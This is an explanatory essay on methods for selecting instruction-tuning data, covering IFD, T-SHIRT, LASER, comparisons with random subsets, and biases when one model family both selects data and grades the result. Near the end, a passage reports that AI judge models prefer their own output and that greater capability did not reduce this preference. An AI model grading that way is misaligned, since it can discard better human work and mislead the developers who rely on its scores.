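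Other methods look for examples that the model finds hard. A common score is instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much the instruction helps a model predict the answer:

IFD = e^(−average Δ)

where Δ is the increase in a token's log-probability when the model sees the instruction. Suppose an answer has four tokens with Δ values of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.2, so the IFD is 0.82. A score just below 1 means that the instruction barely helped, and developers treat such examples as the most worth learning from. They discard examples with scores of 1 or more, where the instruction didn't help at all. But an answer that mostly ignores the question could also score just below 1.

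T-SHIRT makes two changes to IFD. It leaves out tokens that the instruction hardly affects, such as "Einstein" after "Albert". Removing the two zeros from the example above raises the average to 0.4 and lowers the score to 0.67. T-SHIRT also checks whether the score is stable, because Fu and colleagues found that changing "average" to "mean" in an arithmetic question sharply lowered its score. It adds small random disturbances to each example 30 times, uses the average scores to shortlist twice as many examples as it needs, and keeps those whose scores varied least. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, does all the scoring in about 40 minutes for 52,000 examples, but the score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

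A ranking by difficulty also goes out of date as the model learns. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024) recalculated IFD after one pass of training in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, and 55% of the examples then in the top 5% had not been there at the start.

### How LASER ranks examples

Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, developed LASER, which combines quality, difficulty and variety:

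1. A small classifier sorts the instructions into seven types, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.
2. A model estimates how likely an average language model is to get each instruction wrong. Mirza and colleagues trained it on the results of 18 models on 20,000 examples.
3. A judge suited to the type scores the answer. In mathematics, it scores every step and the lowest score counts. For code, it rewrites the program and gives a higher score the more lines it leaves unchanged, then halves the score if the original was wrong. For writing tasks, the score depends on how many of the user's constraints, such as a word limit, the answer meets. Deita's scorer handles factual questions, reasoning and extracting information from text.
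4. The program rescales difficulty and quality to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them.
5. The developer sets a quota for each type. The program divides the examples of that type into as many clusters as the quota and takes the best example from each. It skips clusters in which even the best example scores poorly, and fills those places with the highest-scoring examples left.

Multiplying difficulty and quality scores can rank a flawed answer above a perfect one. A perfect answer to an easy question might score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while a mediocre answer to a hard question scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Clustering limits the harm because examples are mostly ranked against similar ones.

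An error in the data can also make a question look hard. If the answer key is wrong, good models are marked wrong for answering correctly. Before training the difficulty scorer, Mirza and colleagues therefore removed the questions that all 18 models had failed.

The quality judges make many mistakes on individual answers. The code judge was right about 70% of the time on 1,000 test examples. The constraint judge's scores had a correlation of 0.995 with the benchmark's own results when averaged to rank ten models, but only 0.52 on individual answers. Errors can cancel out in a model's average, but selection depends on individual scores, so a judge that is excellent at comparing models can still be unreliable at choosing training data.

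Mirza and colleagues used LASER to choose 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000, then fine-tuned five models and tested them on 13 benchmarks. LASER gave the largest average improvement, ahead of random selection, Deita, choosing the longest answers and training on the full pool. But when they drew the pool almost entirely from two of the seven types of example, no method clearly outperformed random selection.

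### Comparing selection with a random subset

Training on a selected subset often gives better results than training on everything, but training on a random subset can too. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) therefore compared four selection methods with random choice in *Chasing Random*: AlpaGasus, Deita, picking the longest answers, and Cherry, which uses IFD scores from a model first trained on 1,000 varied examples.

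Each method chose 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four data sets. Language models had written the answers in Alpaca and Evol, Databricks employees had written Dolly, and FLAN combined older language tasks. Diddee and Ippolito trained LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, on each subset and on random subsets of the same size. They tested more than 60 combinations on four groups of benchmarks.

On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares two models' answers, only Deita beat random selection in every setting. AlpaGasus, Cherry and choosing the longest answers each failed to do so in at least one. Deita's lead shrank by nearly 15% when the subset grew from 5,000 examples to 10,000. On Dolly, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000.

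The results also depended on the benchmark. Random subsets did worst on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, but were competitive on the average of seven tests that included it. Results on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, were almost unrelated to results on AlpacaEval. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the better of two answers, training on all the examples beat training on any subset.

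The selection scores did contain some information. When Diddee and Ippolito drew random subsets from only the examples that no method had picked, those subsets did worse than all the others in most tests. An ordinary random subset includes some examples that the methods would have picked, which may be why it is hard to beat.

Selecting examples can also take more compute than it saves. The table compares the compute needed to score each data set with the compute needed to train on all of it.

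| Data set | Examples | AlpaGasus | Deita | Cherry | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| FLAN | 88,000 | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
| Evol | 196,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

For all four data sets, choosing examples with Cherry cost more than training on the full set, and choosing them with Deita cost more for three. AlpaGasus always cost less than full training, though the developer must still pay to train on the chosen examples. These comparisons apply to a small model. Training a model ten times as large on a full set would cost roughly ten times as much, while scoring the examples with AlpaGasus or Deita would cost the same.

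### Why random subsets do so well

Selecting only the highest-scoring examples can leave out whole kinds of task. Suppose a data set has 800 everyday questions and 200 mathematics problems, and the mathematics problems are all harder. The hardest 10% would be 100 mathematics problems and no everyday questions, while a random 10% would have about 80 everyday questions and 20 mathematics problems.

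Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this explanation with five difficulty scores, two models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random subsets often matched or beat the subsets chosen for difficulty. To measure coverage, they divided each data set into clusters and compared each subset's mix of clusters with the full set's. The more the mixes differed, the lower the accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

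They then took one random example from each cluster, ignoring difficulty. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection, which already covered those sets well. On Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture of instructions, taking one example per cluster beat every other method when the subset was small.

Coverage helps reconcile LASER's results with those in *Chasing Random*. LASER chose from eight data sets combined and used clusters and quotas to keep the selection varied, while *Chasing Random* tested each data set separately. But coverage doesn't fully explain the difference, since LASER gained nothing from balancing the pool dominated by two types.

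### How strong the newer results are

Many papers compare their method mainly with training on the full data set, which can be an easy baseline to beat. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), one of the two models tested scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher when trained on 10,000 random examples than on the full data set, and this held for all three data sets. The other model scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher with the full data sets.

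In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) report some of the strongest recent gains. They put each candidate example in a model's prompt and measure how much it helps the model predict the answers to related questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained on the top-ranked 10% of the Alpaca-GPT4 data set, compared with 47.5 when trained on all of it. Their main results don't include training on a random 10%, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the choice of examples.

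They also found that hard examples were not especially helpful to the model. The hardest 10% and the most helpful 10% shared 10.1% of their examples in one data set and 14.4% in another, close to the 10% expected by chance.

Fu and colleagues included a random baseline for T-SHIRT. The table shows the average score over eight benchmarks, and the score on one of them, GSM8K, after fine-tuning on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4.

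| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, average | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.2 | 32.8 | 52.5 | 77.1 |
| Random | 43.0 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 33.1 |
| Deita | 45.6 | 45.9 | 56.0 | 82.8 |
| Longest answers | 46.8 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| T-SHIRT | 47.7 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 87.2 |

T-SHIRT beat random selection by 4.7 points for Llama and 7.8 for Qwen, but by only 2.1 and 1.2 points when GSM8K is excluded. Random selection may do poorly on GSM8K because many of the examples it picks have short answers, which teach the model to answer without working through the problem. Choosing the examples with the longest answers captured most of the benefit and beat Deita for both models. Jia and colleagues found the same on the original Alpaca data, where training on the longest 5% gave an average score of 57.8, compared with 53.5 for Deita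 and 47.4 for training on everything.

The best subset size also varies. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance peaked at 50% of one data set and 80% of another. A comparison at a fixed 5% or 10% can therefore favor a method that works well at that size.

The case for selection is stronger when the developer knows what the model will be used for. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) describes a method that uses a small set of test questions for a particular task to learn which examples to choose for it. For mathematics and coding, it beat random selection by 4.9 points on average. Diddee and Ippolito had suggested that selection would be more useful with a known target, because general instruction-following involves too many skills for a single score to rank examples.

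### When one model family selects and grades

Using related models to select the training data and grade the trained model can hide the selector's mistakes. Suppose a judge scores answers as correctness + 0.3 × style. Training on one subset produces a model with correctness 6 and style 5, for a score of 7.5. Training on another produces a model with correctness 7 and style 1, for a score of 7.3. If the judge picks the first subset for its style and then grades both models, the grades will seem to confirm its choice, even though the second model is more often correct.

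Han and Huang's comparison used OpenAI models at several stages. GPT-4 wrote the answers in Alpaca-GPT4, and Deita's complexity scorer, trained on ChatGPT's ratings, helped choose the related questions. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the trained models' answers and rated the model trained on the selected 10% higher. This overlap can't explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose on GSM8K and other tests with fixed answers. Both models were also trained on GPT-4's answers, so a preference for that style would have helped both to some extent.

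Mirza and colleagues suspect a similar problem with MT-Bench, a chatbot test judged by a model. LASER and random selection scored about the same on it. Every subset contained answers written by GPT-4, which are known to strongly influence the results and may have hidden differences between the subsets.

More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and could increase it. A judge with this preference could discard human demonstrations that are better than its own answers.

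Length can bias both selection and grading. Mirza and colleagues found that Deita's complexity score strongly favors long text. On the grading side, AlpacaEval reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. When Han and Huang fine-tuned Llama on WizardLM, a data set of more complex instructions, the model trained on their selected 10% had a raw win rate of 6.1%, against 6.0% for the full data. After the adjustment, the full data led by 14.8% to 13.1%. All four competing selection methods also fell behind the full data after the adjustment. Diddee and Ippolito used the adjusted rate throughout, which may be one reason their results were less favorable to selection.

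### Human answers ranked first by default

Some methods rank answers without a judge. In SPIN (2024), short for self-play fine-tuning, the model writes its own answer to each instruction in a fine-tuning data set. SPIN treats the data set's answer as better and trains the model to make that answer more likely and its own less likely, using a loss much like DPO's. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. The SPIN paper describes the preferred answers as human, although its main experiments used a data set written by ChatGPT.

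This ranking can start out mostly right and become mostly wrong as the model improves. Suppose the human answers to a set of questions are right 80% of the time, and the model's mistakes are independent of the human ones. The table counts pairs in which exactly one answer is right.

| Model's accuracy | Only the human is right | Only the model is right | Share of these pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
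| 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 31% |

At first, training on the labels makes the model more accurate. Once its accuracy reaches 80%, the labels no longer push it towards right or wrong answers. If the model starts at 90%, most of the informative pairs have the wrong answer labeled as better, so training pushes its accuracy back towards 80%. For example, if the model is more accurate because it checks its work, training may teach it to stop checking.

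In theory, SPIN's training ends when the model's answers are indistinguishable from those in the data set. Ordinary fine-tuning also trains the model towards the data set's answers, but SPIN directly lowers the probability of the model's own answers, including correct ones. LEOPARD, a 2025 method, similarly assumes that demonstrations should rank above a system's current behavior.

Whether human answers deserve the top rank depends on the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart and Epoch's designer produced a clean one. But Epoch dropped a simpler chart task from its tests because the model usually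 produced an acceptable chart on the first try. In medicine, the physicians' written answers in *ClinConsensus* met fewer of the grading criteria than the models' answers.

A developer could have a judge compare the human and model answers in each pair, then drop the pairs in which the model's answer is better. But if the judge is a model that prefers its own writing, it may also drop good human answers. For mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of tests can settle many of these comparisons without relying on a judge's preferences.
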